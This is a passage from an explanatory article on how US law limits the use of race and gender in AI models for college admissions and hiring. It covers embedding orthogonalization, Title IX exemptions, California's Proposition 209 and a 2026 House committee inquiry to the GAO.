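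The Supreme Court rejected racial balancing as a goal in the 2023 ruling. Employers face a similar limit. In 2009 the Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because of the racial pattern in the scores. The city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and it lacked that evidence. Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs based on race or sex.

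Removing race from an embedding, by orthogonalization or another method, is less clearly unlawful. The finished model doesn't use an applicant's recorded race, but programmers need data on race to build it, and complete erasure makes selection rates equal across racial groups. A university could argue that it only meant to keep the model from detecting race. If its emails showed that it wanted a particular racial mix, the Justice Department would probably object. Redacting the same identity cues from every file carries less legal risk because it involves no demographic target.

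### How the rules for gender differ

When government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. To classify people by sex, the government needs an "exceedingly persuasive" justification and a substantial connection to an important objective. That standard is demanding but easier to meet than strict scrutiny. The 2023 ruling concerned race and didn't decide whether colleges may consider gender.

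Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 prohibits sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money, but its rules on admission exempt private undergraduate colleges. Whether a college may prefer women or men therefore depends on what kind of institution it is:

| Institution | Preference by race | Preference by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Private undergraduate college with federal funding | Unlawful | Exempt from Title IX |
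| Private graduate program with federal funding | Unlawful | Unlawful under Title IX |
| Public university | Unlawful | Generally unlawful under Title IX |
| Employer covered by Title VII | Generally unlawful | Generally unlawful |

A private college whose model favors men because of pronouns in recommendation letters might not violate Title IX, although state law could prohibit it. The same model would be much riskier legally in a master's program like the one Isley and colleagues studied. The Justice Department's 2025 guidance applies the same intent test to proxies for sex as to proxies for race.

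### California since Proposition 209

In 1996, California voters passed Proposition 209, which banned preferences based on race, sex, color, ethnicity or national origin in public education, hiring and contracting. The University of California admitted its first undergraduate class under the ban in 1998. The university later told the Supreme Court that the number of new students from underrepresented minorities had dropped by half or more at its most selective campuses. Voters rejected a repeal in 2020.

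The applicants who wrote the University of California essays discussed earlier were therefore applying to a university that couldn't legally prefer any race or gender. Their essays still contained strong gender cues, and a third of Latino applicants used some Spanish, so banning preferences doesn't remove these signals from the text.

After the Justice Department accused Berkeley's law school of discrimination in September 2026, its dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, argued that Proposition 209 allows a public university to want a diverse class and to consider hardship. He said that schools may pursue diversity "so long as they give no preferences based on race", and denied that Berkeley gives any, according to The College Fix. The federal guidance is stricter, since it treats even neutral measures as legally risky if a school adopts them to change its racial makeup.

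### The House committee's inquiry

In a letter dated September 7, 2026, Tim Walberg, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and spending for Congress, how widely colleges use AI to choose students and award scholarships. He also asked how colleges check that the AI's outputs are accurate and "treat applicants impartially", and how they deal with applicants who use AI themselves.

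Walberg noted that some colleges say AI only supplements human review, while other reports suggest that some use it, or are considering using it, for final decisions. He told Mitchell that he hoped the GAO's work would help determine "whether Congress should act" (*House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*, 2026).

The letter doesn't name any university or mention race, gender or proxies. The question about impartial treatment is broad enough for the GAO to examine these topics, but a college could answer it by describing its accuracy checks without testing whether its model can infer an applicant's race from an essay.
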